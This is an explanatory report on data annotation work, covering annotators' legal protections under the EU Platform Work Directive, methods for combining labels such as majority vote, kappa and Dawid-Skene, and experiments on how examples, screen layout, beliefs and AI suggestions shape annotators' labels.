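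Unions can make it safer to object to a manager by winning workplace protections, even if they never discuss labels. In 2024, workers who supported Google's help service through the contractor Accenture won a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that records keystrokes and mouse movements. On Mechanical Turk, the worker organisation Turkopticon collects reviews of clients and has petitioned against mass rejections of work. Workers can learn from the reviews which clients reject good work, but the reviews do not oblige those clients to reconsider it.

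Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for Accenture, said her team spent about a quarter of each day dealing with complaints about errors. The client wanted the writers to prove that its own AI tool had introduced the errors. They could search the version history for evidence, which annotators usually cannot do. But even when they proved the tool was at fault, they still had to fix the errors.

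### Explanations and human review in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers a legal way to challenge some decisions made by software. It requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and to have a person make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and provide a private channel where workers can talk and organise. The directive treats people whose work is controlled by a platform as employees unless the company proves otherwise.

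Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the most relevant rules for a rejected task. If an automated system makes or supports a decision to suspend an account or refuse payment, the platform must give its reasons in writing. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Both contractors and employees have these rights. The Outlier worker who waited three months for a manager to intervene would have had a much better chance of a prompt answer under these rules.

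A human reviewer may still reach the wrong decision. Suppose software refuses to pay an annotator for failing a gold question whose stored answer is wrong. If the reviewer only checks the annotator's label against that answer, the refusal will stand. Even if the reviewer notices the mistake and pays the annotator, the platform may leave the wrong answer in the dataset. The directive protects people from unfair treatment, but any improvement in the labels depends on what the platform does with a successful complaint.

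### Which annotators can use these rights

The directive covers online work as well as the drivers and couriers it is best known for protecting. According to the lawyers Parekh and Bell in *EU Platform Work Directive*, it applies only to a business that provides a service at least partly by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. A labelling platform that distributes tasks and scores the answers by software seems to meet all four conditions.

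It is harder to say whether the directive covers a labelling company with an office and team leaders. If software tracks its annotators' output, the company may qualify as a platform, but it could argue that it is an ordinary outsourcing firm whose managers make the decisions. Luciana's colleagues might therefore have to show that their employer is a platform before they could use the directive. Spain already presumes that some platform workers are employees, but only in delivery.

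The directive also applies only to work done in the EU. A platform based in California has to comply when it manages an annotator in Milan, even through an intermediary, but the directive doesn't cover an annotator in Nairobi, even if the client is in Berlin. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify a new International Labour Organization treaty on platform work, which could extend protection to countries where much of the labelling takes place.

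Most EU countries have not yet put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a count by the news outlet EUobserver cited in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

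National law will also determine how much influence workers have as a group. In Germany, works councils can normally negotiate over technology that monitors employees. But in January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area managed purely through an app was not an establishment that could have its own council. Parekh and Bell expect that such workers will need another way to exercise their consultation rights under the new law. In Ireland, where many workplaces have no worker representatives, companies will probably be able to inform workers directly. A company there might explain a new scoring system to its annotators without anyone having negotiated over how it treats disagreement.

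## Statistical methods for turning several labels into one

On many projects, several people label the same item and a formula combines their answers into one. Dissenting labels drop out of the file without anyone rejecting them, so a right to appeal rejected labels doesn't help the annotators who gave them. Statisticians designed these formulas to recover a true answer from people who make mistakes, and the formulas work well when there is a true answer and the mistakes are unrelated. They can give misleading results when annotators disagree because they interpret a post differently, or agree because they have all learnt what the client wants.

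### Majority vote

A majority vote works because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If three annotators each label 80 per cent of posts correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority label will be correct for 89.6 per cent of posts. With five annotators, the figure is 94.2 per cent.

The gain from majority voting disappears if annotators all make the same mistakes, for example because they follow the same guide. If a post is so misleading that each of three annotators has only a 40 per cent chance of reading it correctly, voting lowers the chance of a correct label to 35.2 per cent.

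Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when majority vote is the best possible way to combine labels. They considered questions with two possible answers and annotators who all make mistakes at the same rate, below 50 per cent. Majority vote is then the best method only if each answer is correct for a larger share of the questions than annotators get wrong. For example, if annotators judging whether posts are hateful are wrong 20 per cent of the time, majority vote is best only if between 20 and 80 per cent of the posts are hateful.

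Hateful posts are often much rarer than that. Suppose they make up 5 per cent of posts, so that the odds against a post being hateful are 19 to 1. Each vote from an annotator who is right 80 per cent of the time changes the odds by a factor of four. If two annotators choose "hateful" and one chooses "not hateful", two opposing votes cancel out and the third reduces the odds against to 4.75 to 1. The majority label would then be wrong more than four times out of five. Only a unanimous vote would make "hateful" the better guess, with odds of about 3.4 to 1 in favour.

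Majority voting is the method that dataset builders report most often. Klie and colleagues found it in 34 per cent of publications, but this figure understates its use because many publications did not explain their method. Among those that did, the share was roughly two-thirds. In 8 per cent of publications, extra workers or experts broke ties.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, found a similar pattern in 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse, covering 36 languages. Dataset creators used a simple majority to decide the label in 48 of them, brought in additional annotators in another 27, held meetings to resolve disagreements in 8, and discarded the disputed items in 9. Discarding these items removes the hardest cases, just as skipping did at the Indian labelling centre. In a few datasets, the creators counted a tie as hateful or changed the number of votes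 needed for that label. Neither survey covers private commercial datasets, where a reviewer or client may make the final decision more often.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Before combining labels, project managers often check how much annotators agree. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures agreement between two people, corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

| | B: offensive | B: not offensive | Total |
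|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not offensive | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them calls 30 per cent of the posts offensive. If they did so at random, both would choose "offensive" for 9 per cent of posts (0.3 × 0.3) and "not offensive" for 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), which gives a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

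kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

This counts as "moderate" on one widely used scale, but Klie and colleagues warn that the boundaries on such scales are arbitrary. Kappa can also be very low when nearly all the labels match. If two annotators label 100 posts, both call the same 96 harmless, and each marks a different two of the other four as offensive, they agree on 96 per cent of the posts but kappa is slightly below zero.

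A supervisor can raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. Suppose the supervisor tells A and B to copy the supervisor's label whenever a post is doubtful, and they do this for the 20 posts they disagreed about. If the question has a true answer, one of them was right about each of those posts, so 20 of their 40 labels were correct. If the supervisor is right about 10 of the posts, both annotators now label those 10 correctly and the other 10 incorrectly, which again makes 20 correct labels, but kappa has risen from 0.52 to 1. If the supervisor were right about only 5 of the 20, kappa would still be 1, with 10 fewer correct labels.

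Kappa would also be 1 if the supervisor had been right about all 20. To find out whether the supervisor was right, somebody has to compare the labels with the facts, or with labels from people who did not hear the instruction. Klie and colleagues point out more generally that agreement shows the process is repeatable, which is necessary for good labels but not sufficient. Of the publications that reported an agreement score, 52 per cent did not interpret it.

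A low score can be equally hard to interpret. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines the labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, agreement ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which conventional guidelines would treat as unusable. But one assistant had chosen an emotion for only 184 passages, while the others had for 1,593 and 1,369, so much of the apparent disagreement came from blanks. In other passages, two assistants chose different emotions that often went together, and both could have been right. A manager who sees only the score might retrain everyone, when only one person needed a reminder to fill in the form.

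### Estimating the truth and the annotators together

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the best voting rule for recovering a true answer depends on the kinds of errors voters are assumed to make. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating annotators' errors from their labels, without knowing any of the right answers. It became the basis for many later methods, according to *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement.

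Dawid and Skene assumed that every item has one true label, which nobody can see. Each annotator has a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, with the probability of each answer for each true label. For example, one annotator might call 90 per cent of truly offensive posts offensive, but also 5 per cent of harmless ones. Another might catch every offensive post and wrongly mark a third of the harmless ones. The probability of getting a particular set of labels for one post is then:

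P(offensive) × P(these labels if offensive) + P(not offensive) × P(these labels if not offensive)

The probability of a post's labels, given that the post is offensive, is the product of each annotator's probability of giving the answer they gave. The estimated error rates are the ones that make the whole collection of labels most probable.

The method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the annotators' error rates, because each is needed to work out the other. It starts with the vote shares, so a post that three out of five annotators called offensive has a 60 per cent probability of being offensive. It provisionally treats these probabilities as correct and calculates each annotator's error rates from them. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability for every post, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until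 the numbers stop changing.

Besides a single true label, the method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, and at the same rate on easy and difficult posts with the same true label. Most annotators must also do better than guessing, or the method can get the labels the wrong way round. Managerial control can easily break this independence. Annotators who have learnt a reviewer's preferences from the same error log will give the same answers to doubtful posts, and the method will count their agreement as evidence that they are all reliable.

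The method can also make a consistent minority look incompetent. For example, five annotators might label 100 posts and all agree that 20 are offensive and 60 are harmless. The remaining 20 posts contain a word that three annotators take for a slur. The other two annotators grew up where people use the word as a friendly greeting, and they call all 20 harmless.

The disputed posts start with a 60 per cent probability of being offensive. In the first round, the two dissenters therefore appear to miss 37.5 per cent of offensive posts, while the other three appear to mark about 12 per cent of harmless posts as offensive. These error rates raise the probability that the disputed posts are offensive to about 98 per cent, and further rounds raise it to practically 100 per cent. The three then appear to have made no errors, and the two dissenters appear to have missed 20 of the 40 offensive posts.

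A majority vote would have chosen the same labels without producing error rates for the annotators. A manager who used these rates to decide whom to keep would dismiss the two people who knew the word best. If they stayed, their future judgements that a post was harmless would count for less than their colleagues'. The dissenters may have been right about whether the writers were greeting someone, which is a question of fact. But whether the word offends depends on who reads it, so there is no single true label for the method to find.

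A minority can also benefit. If three annotators answer almost at random and two give careful answers that fit together, the method can give more weight to the two, whereas a majority vote would often go against them. The method is best at separating careful work from careless work. Sirotkina therefore recommends weighting by reliability for factual questions, such as whether a bill has passed. She warns that for evaluative questions it favours whichever group dominates the pool of annotators. She also warns against keeping every label for a factual question, because this can make random errors look like perspectives.

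Some newer methods relax the assumption of a single truth. NUTMEG, which Xu and Jurgens describe, estimates a separate answer for each demographic group. It could preserve both readings of the word in the example if the client had recorded where the annotators grew up. In the hate speech survey by Wang and colleagues, 78 of the 135 datasets had no reported demographic information about annotators.

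A majority vote sometimes works better than more complicated methods. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses one to combine labels from eleven language models, and cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid and Skene's method when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) trained models on images of Indian traffic, using labels from a majority vote and from STAPLE, another method that estimates reliability. The majority-vote labels produced the better models. If annotators are about equally good, weighting them gains little, and errors in the weights can do harm. *SCRum-9* (2025), a multilingual dataset about rumours on social media, leaves the choice of method to users and provides code for eight, including a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method, and votes weighted by annotators'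 stated confidence.

### Weighting by agreement with the client

A platform that uses gold questions can estimate annotators' reliability by comparing their answers with stored ones, rather than from their labels alone. Purificato and colleagues credit Nitzan and Paroush (1981) with showing that the best way to use this information is to weight each vote according to the odds that the person is right.

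Suppose a client has written the gold answers. One annotator matches them 95 per cent of the time and two others match them 60 per cent of the time. On a new post, the first annotator says "offensive" and the other two say "not offensive". A majority vote gives "not offensive". Weighting reverses this. The first annotator's odds of matching the client are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the others' are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, and annotators err independently and equally often in each direction, the odds for "offensive" are:

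19 / (1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 8.4 to 1

This is a probability of about 89 per cent. It would take eight annotators with scores of 60 per cent to outvote the first.

Weighting the labels is a useful correction if the question is whether a shopper took an apple and the client has carefully checked the gold answers against the video. The first annotator is accurate and the other two are not much better than chance, so the weighted label is much more likely to be true.

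If the gold answers are the client's opinions, the score of 95 per cent measures how often the annotator shares or correctly guesses them. The figure of 8.4 to 1 then gives the odds that the client would call the post offensive. A company enforcing its own content policy may want exactly that, but one that wants to know how readers feel about the post gets only an estimate of its own opinion, based largely on the first annotator's label.

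The score of 60 per cent is also ambiguous. One of the two annotators could be guessing most of the time, while the other might match the client on all 60 gold questions about plain insults and differ on all 40 about jokes at immigrants' expense. They would get the same weight, although the second is completely consistent. The calculation would also get the client's opinion wrong. If the new post is such a joke, the second annotator's "not offensive" suggests that the client would call it offensive, whereas the same answer about a plain insult is strong evidence that the client would not.

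The weights can be unstable when there are few gold questions. A score of 95 per cent on 20 questions means one missed answer. A second miss would reduce the first annotator's odds from 19 to 9, and the combined odds from 8.4 to 4. If the stored answer to that question was wrong, the client's own mistake has halved the influence of its best annotator, and a few more such mistakes could get the annotator banned on some platforms.

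Publications on research datasets seldom report using gold questions. Klie and colleagues found them in 9 per cent of the publications with human annotation that they examined. Gold questions may be much more common in commercial work, since all three platforms in Miceli and Posada's Venezuelan study used stored answers.

### Gold questions as an incentive

Annotators whose pay depends on gold questions have a reason to change how they work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work but cannot observe the effort. The company first announces a basic payment and a bonus. The annotator then decides how hard to work, weighing the chance of a bonus against the effort required. The company estimates that effort from the answers to *n* gold questions and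 pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

Liu and colleagues proved that the company's loss, compared with a situation where it could see and control annotators' effort, falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold questions in the test. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would make this quantity about 2.4 times smaller. If annotators' effort stayed the same, the risk of wrongly failing a good annotator would fall exponentially as *n* grew. But when careful work almost guarantees the bonus, an annotator can save effort by working only slightly above the pass mark, where luck still matters.

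They conclude that gold questions should have answers that are close to certain, and should look like the rest of the work so that annotators can't save their effort for the test. Their own gold questions asked which of two chatbot answers was better. To find clear cases, they used a reward model, trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers, and picked the pairs for which its predictions were most certain. In most of the six datasets they checked, the reward model agreed with the human label in over 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of cases.

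Liu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. They compared these gold questions with obvious attention checks that told people which option to select. Annotators who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the other tasks than those who made a mistake, and this gap was wider than the one for the attention checks. The realistic gold questions were therefore better at identifying careful workers. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the gold questions influenced behaviour more strongly, but the comparison does not establish this because it does not show that people worked more carefully with these questions than without them.

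Annotators in the model differ only in their effort. In one version, a fully committed annotator chooses between two answers with the same probabilities as the whole population, and an uncommitted one picks at random. The model doesn't include annotators who work hard and reach unusual conclusions, so a test based on it could mistake them for lazy ones. For example, suppose there are 50 gold questions, 5 of them are matters of opinion, and the bonus requires 46 matches. A careful annotator who disagrees with the client about all 5 will get 45 matches and lose the bonus, but could earn it by giving the client's answer to one of them.

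Requiring nearly certain answers would exclude those five questions, in line with Fleisig and colleagues' advice. Using a reward model to find such questions is riskier. The model is trained on earlier annotators' labels, so it may assign high confidence to an answer because those annotators shared a background or had learnt to give the label their client expected. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could check the selection, which would help unless the experts all shared that background too.

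### Whether aggregation erases minority views

Munir and colleagues make a much broader complaint in their review, *The Consensus Trap*. They call majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination" and argue that statistical models wrongly treat differences of perspective as errors.

Suppose one in five annotators belongs to a group whose members all find a certain comment offensive, and nobody else does. Three annotators chosen at random will give it a majority label of "offensive" only 10.4 per cent of the time. With five annotators, the figure falls to 5.8 per cent. Hiring more annotators reduces the effect of random mistakes, but here it also makes the group's view less likely to become the final label. The practical effect depends on how often people disagree along group lines, which has to be measured.

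The review started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. Munir and colleagues cut these to 3,043 by keyword, then to 489 by title and abstract, and then to 346 by reading the full texts. At the title and abstract stage, a paper went forward if two of the three reviewers agreed, and the team discussed disputed cases until it reached a consensus. Three researchers then looked for recurring themes.

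This is a reasonable way to map a debate, but it cannot measure how often aggregation silences a group, because the review neither counts how many of the 346 papers tested that claim nor combines their results. The selection also favoured research on people and society. Papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had to pass a stricter keyword filter, and 18 were included, compared with 108 from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The review excluded journals.

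Munir and colleagues cite 17 works for the statement about discrimination. Some are clearly relevant, including one on how annotators' demographics affect sentiment labels. In another, Gordon and colleagues (2022) predicted how juries of different composition would judge comments, and found that changing the jury changed 14 per cent of the decisions about toxicity. This is good evidence that it matters whose votes count, at least for a significant minority of comments, but it does not show that ordinary majority votes regularly favour one group. The titles of other works suggest different subjects, such as making machine translation sound more natural, asking annotators how confident they are about audio labels, and the instability of crowdsourced rankings. These works may contain relevant findings, but the number of citations is not a reliable guide to how many studies have demonstrated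 discrimination.

Munir and colleagues also write that consensus typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective, citing the jury study and one other work. They cite an earlier paper by Gordon and colleagues (2021), and one other, for the claim that models perform much worse for marginalised users when those users' perspectives are averaged out. Elsewhere in the review, Munir and colleagues describe the 2021 finding differently, saying that performance scores fall when researchers take disagreement into account. The scores would fall even if the disagreement had nothing to do with race or gender.

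They also overstate their case against agreement scores by claiming that scores can be high only if someone eliminates divergent annotators or labels. Röttger and colleagues achieved high agreement by giving annotators detailed guidelines. Some disagreement is also just inconsistency, and a vote that cancels it out does not suppress anyone's view. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks.

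The complaint is therefore justified for value judgements on which groups differ, but the review does not show that majority voting generally discriminates. It recommends keeping the distribution of labels, which would at least record that 20 per cent of annotators found the comment in the example offensive. However, Öhman and colleagues found that vote shares still do not show which annotators produced a pattern. The same 20 per cent could come from one annotator in five who objects to every such comment, or from five annotators who each press the wrong key one time in five.

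To tell these apart, a client has to keep each annotator's individual labels, linked to an anonymous identifier. Dawid and Skene's method needs the same information, so a client that uses the method to find unreliable annotators can also check whether those annotators disagree with everyone at random or consistently disagree with the majority about the same kind of post.

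## Experiments on why annotators disagree

Two annotators may consistently label the same kind of post differently because one has misunderstood a rule or because they have different views of what is offensive, and their labels alone cannot show which. Researchers can test such explanations by changing one feature of a task while keeping the items the same, or by measuring annotators' beliefs and comparing them with their labels. They have found that examples, screen layout and suggestions from AI models all influence what annotators write or choose, and that beliefs can predict labels better than gender or education does. Most participants were crowd workers or students, not employees with a manager, so the experiments provide much less evidence about how people respond to a manager than about how they respond to a task.

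### Examples in the instructions

Instructions usually include a few examples, which annotators may treat as a pattern to follow. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this in 14 datasets that test how well AI systems understand language. The annotators wrote questions instead of choosing labels. For one set of questions, about how long events last, every example in the instructions used the words "how long", and so did 87.6 per cent of the annotators' questions. On average across the datasets, about 73 per cent of a dataset's examples shared one pattern of words, and about 61 per cent of its collected questions followed that pattern.

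This match does not prove that annotators copied the examples, because "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with and without the examples. In one, "how long" made up 38 per cent of the questions written without examples and 68 per cent of those written with them. In the other, "What is the name" rose from 8 to 32 per cent. The examples made both phrasings much more common, but with only ten participants, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

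Annotators who choose from a fixed list of labels have less to copy, but examples could still mislead them. If every hateful example in the guidelines contains a slur, annotators may pass over a hateful sentence without one, such as "You lot ruin every neighbourhood you move into". They would all make the same choice, and their high agreement would hide the fault in the guidelines. Parmar and colleagues did not test this kind of labelling. They suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of examples, which would at least prevent everyone from copying the same ones.

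### One screen or two

The layout of a task can also change its labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 US annotators through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five versions of a task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. Every group received the same definitions and labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

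| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

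Each layout produced about 9,000 answers to each question, so the gap between 26.8 and 33.5 per cent amounts to nearly 600 extra hate speech labels on the same tweets. Annotators used each label least often when both questions were on one screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Among annotators who went through all their tweets twice, those who came to a label second used it less often than those who started with it, and fatigue is one possible reason.

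The order of the questions may matter less than earlier research suggested. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6 per cent of tweets when asked about it first, and in 39.3 per cent when asked about it second. In their own experiment, switching the order of the questions about each tweet made a difference of only 1.4 percentage points.

The researchers also compared the groups' most common label for each tweet and found many differences. Some of these would have occurred without any change in layout, since three annotators will often disagree with another three. To measure the effect of layout on individual tweets, the researchers would also have needed two separate groups using the same layout. The overall percentages are better evidence of layout's effect, but they don't show which layout is the most accurate, because these tweets have no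 independently established correct labels.

Whoever designs the screen can therefore change how much of a dataset is labelled as hate speech without altering a definition or overruling anyone. A client that sends half its data to a labelling company and half to a platform might blame the annotators for differences in the labels that come from the software.

### Beliefs and demographic groups

Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the US to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 online posts. The participants gave their own opinions instead of applying a definition, and then answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people. The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts. The correlation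 was −0.57, so differences in these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. More conservative participants also found the posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.44.

Demographic differences were smaller. Women rated the five posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Black participants rated the posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. The researchers had also expected the two groups to differ in how offensive they found posts written in African American English, but there was no significant difference.

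Part of the main correlation follows almost by definition. The questions about racist beliefs covered denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. Sap and colleagues had also hand-picked the 15 posts as clear examples of their type. In a second study, however, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and those with more racist beliefs again found the anti-Black posts less racist. The researchers measured beliefs without trying to change them, so their results don't show that the beliefs caused the differences in ratings.

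More recent studies disagree about how much demographic groups matter. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels for sexism in tweets and attributed 92 per cent of the variation to differences between the tweets. Annotators' demographics and unexplained error together made up the other 8 per cent. Gender and age had no significant effect, but the odds of a Black annotator labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White annotator.

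These findings are compatible if most tweets are easy to judge. If a White annotator has a 1 per cent chance of calling a harmless tweet sexist, a Black annotator whose odds are 5.5 times as high has a chance of about 5 per cent. For a borderline tweet, the same odds ratio raises the chance from 50 per cent to about 85 per cent. Annotators' demographics can therefore explain little about a dataset as a whole but still strongly affect the labels of many borderline tweets.

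Other researchers have tested whether knowing annotators' demographics helps a model predict their labels. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues trained models on toxicity labels with a separate component for each demographic group. These models did no better than ones with randomly shuffled groups. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reached a different conclusion using the same data, so the dispute is at least partly about how to build the model.

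*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant associations between labels and annotators' backgrounds. It also notes that some earlier studies credited demographic information with improving predictions but did not check whether annotators' ID numbers would work as well. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Black woman over 60, a model given these details can learn her personal habits and appear to have learnt something about older Black women in general.

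Even when groups differ, the difference may be small or have little to do with values. In *P1SCO* (2026), a study of how people label social dimensions of online text, men assigned more labels per example than women, and the two groups favoured different labels. The second difference was statistically significant, but a large dataset can make even a slight difference significant. Men may have assigned more labels simply because they were more willing to add another one.

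More specific information about annotators may be more useful for predicting their labels. Fleisig and colleagues report that annotators' social media use and their opinions on whether toxic content online is a problem greatly help to predict their hate speech labels. Race also helps, but gender and education do not. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of political images from 5,575 US adults and found that the identities that divide people vary from image to image. An average over many images can therefore hide a strong division over a few of them.

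A client who wants a range of views cannot rely on hiring equal numbers of men and women. But selecting staff by their beliefs about race would be awkward for an employer, and employees who depend on the job might not answer questions about those beliefs honestly, whereas the participants in Sap and colleagues' research had much less to lose by doing so.

### Following a model's suggestion

Annotators now often check labels suggested by an AI model instead of starting from nothing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how these suggestions affect labelling when a task has several reasonable answers. They recruited 410 annotators on Prolific to label the themes in quotations from community discussions. The main experiment used 200 quotations about health and vaccination in New York. For each quotation, five annotators worked without help, and other groups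 of five saw suggestions from GPT-4, a much older model than those now in use.

Without help, a majority of the five annotators chose 40 per cent of the labels on GPT-4's list. When the software showed those labels as suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87 per cent of them, depending on how they were displayed. All five annotators agreed on 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without help, and on 38 per cent when the software had already highlighted them. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the discussions. The majority found four quotations in which people said they based decisions about vaccination on data when working without help, and 19 when working with suggestions.

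Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 out of 1 against the majority label from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

The annotators may have been right to accept some suggestions, which could have pointed them to themes they had missed. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often with suggestions than without, so they had not stopped reading. But the quotations had no answer key, so the experiment cannot show whether the labels improved.

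Annotators sometimes accept one part of a model's suggestion more readily than another. For *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 annotators to mark events in videos like those from security cameras and to say whether each event was normal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five in which a model had proposed timings and labels. The proposals reduced the average time by 23 per cent and made annotators more consistent with one another, but the variety of labels changed only slightly. The annotators apparently agreed more about when events began and ended, but not much more about how to label them. The sample was small, and the researchers had no independent record of the correct timings.

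Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used questions with checkable answers. They showed 2,784 annotators ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Annotators caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of those where the figure broke the definitions in the instructions, even though every screen showed those definitions at the bottom.

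Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes annotators would have made without them. Annotators who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no difference. Among the 1,230 annotators who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI were more accurate.

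A possible bonus of 75 pence is a poor substitute for the pressures of a job. Employees with an hourly target have more reason to accept a doubtful suggestion, since correcting it takes time. Some workers in Zhang and colleagues' fieldwork in China deferred to software. But employees who have spent weeks on a project may know its rules much better than someone who has just read three screens of instructions.

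An experiment with X-rays shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI suggestions reduce errors. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI model. The model's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent, as judged by the labels published with the images.

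A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels, and judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call healthy or diseased. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent with the model's help. This gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though two secondary tests found a small benefit.

Most of the original improvement had come from the 23 uncertain images. The researchers had trained the model on labels from the same public collection, and the model's advice led students towards those labels on images where the experts saw no clear answer. The students disagreed less with the published labels, but there is little evidence that they became better at recognising the disease. The panel is also an imperfect standard, because its members' independent grades agreed only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.18) and tended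 to be more severe than the published labels.

### Voting, reviewing and discussing

Reviewers at a labelling company also begin with somebody else's answer. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) tested both this arrangement and independent work on a question of fact. They asked 24 students to find and outline small solar panels in aerial photographs. Some worked independently, and a vote decided which marks to keep. Others worked in turn, each reviewing what the previous students had marked. Under every arrangement, the students overlooked real panels more often than they marked panels that did not exist.

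A reviewer who only checks existing marks cannot find a panel that everyone else has overlooked, so it makes sense to have someone search the photograph without seeing those marks. The reviewers in this experiment were fellow students, and a reviewer with authority over annotators might behave differently. The six students who had worked on professional annotation projects, for an average of 22 months, did not perform significantly better than the others. With so few experienced people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

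Discussion has an advantage over voting when one person has noticed something the others missed. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* compared the two methods using separate panels of radiologists who read chest X-rays. The majority votes of two panels agreed more often than individual radiologists did, but still frequently differed on several major findings. When panel members discussed their disagreements, usually for no more than two rounds, the two panels' conclusions became more similar for most findings.

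Agreement between separate panels is more informative than agreement within one. If members had given in to the most forceful person on their panel, there would be no obvious reason for two panels to move closer together. Members of both panels may instead have pointed out the same visible details. But radiologists with similar training can also share the same mistaken ideas, and the comparison measured only agreement, so it does not establish that discussion produced more correct diagnoses than voting.

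None of these experiments varied the seniority of the person who settles a disagreement. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets of eye images and found that some teams settled disagreements by discussion or majority vote, while others brought in a senior clinician. Because the review only describes what teams did, it cannot show whether the senior clinicians improved the labels.

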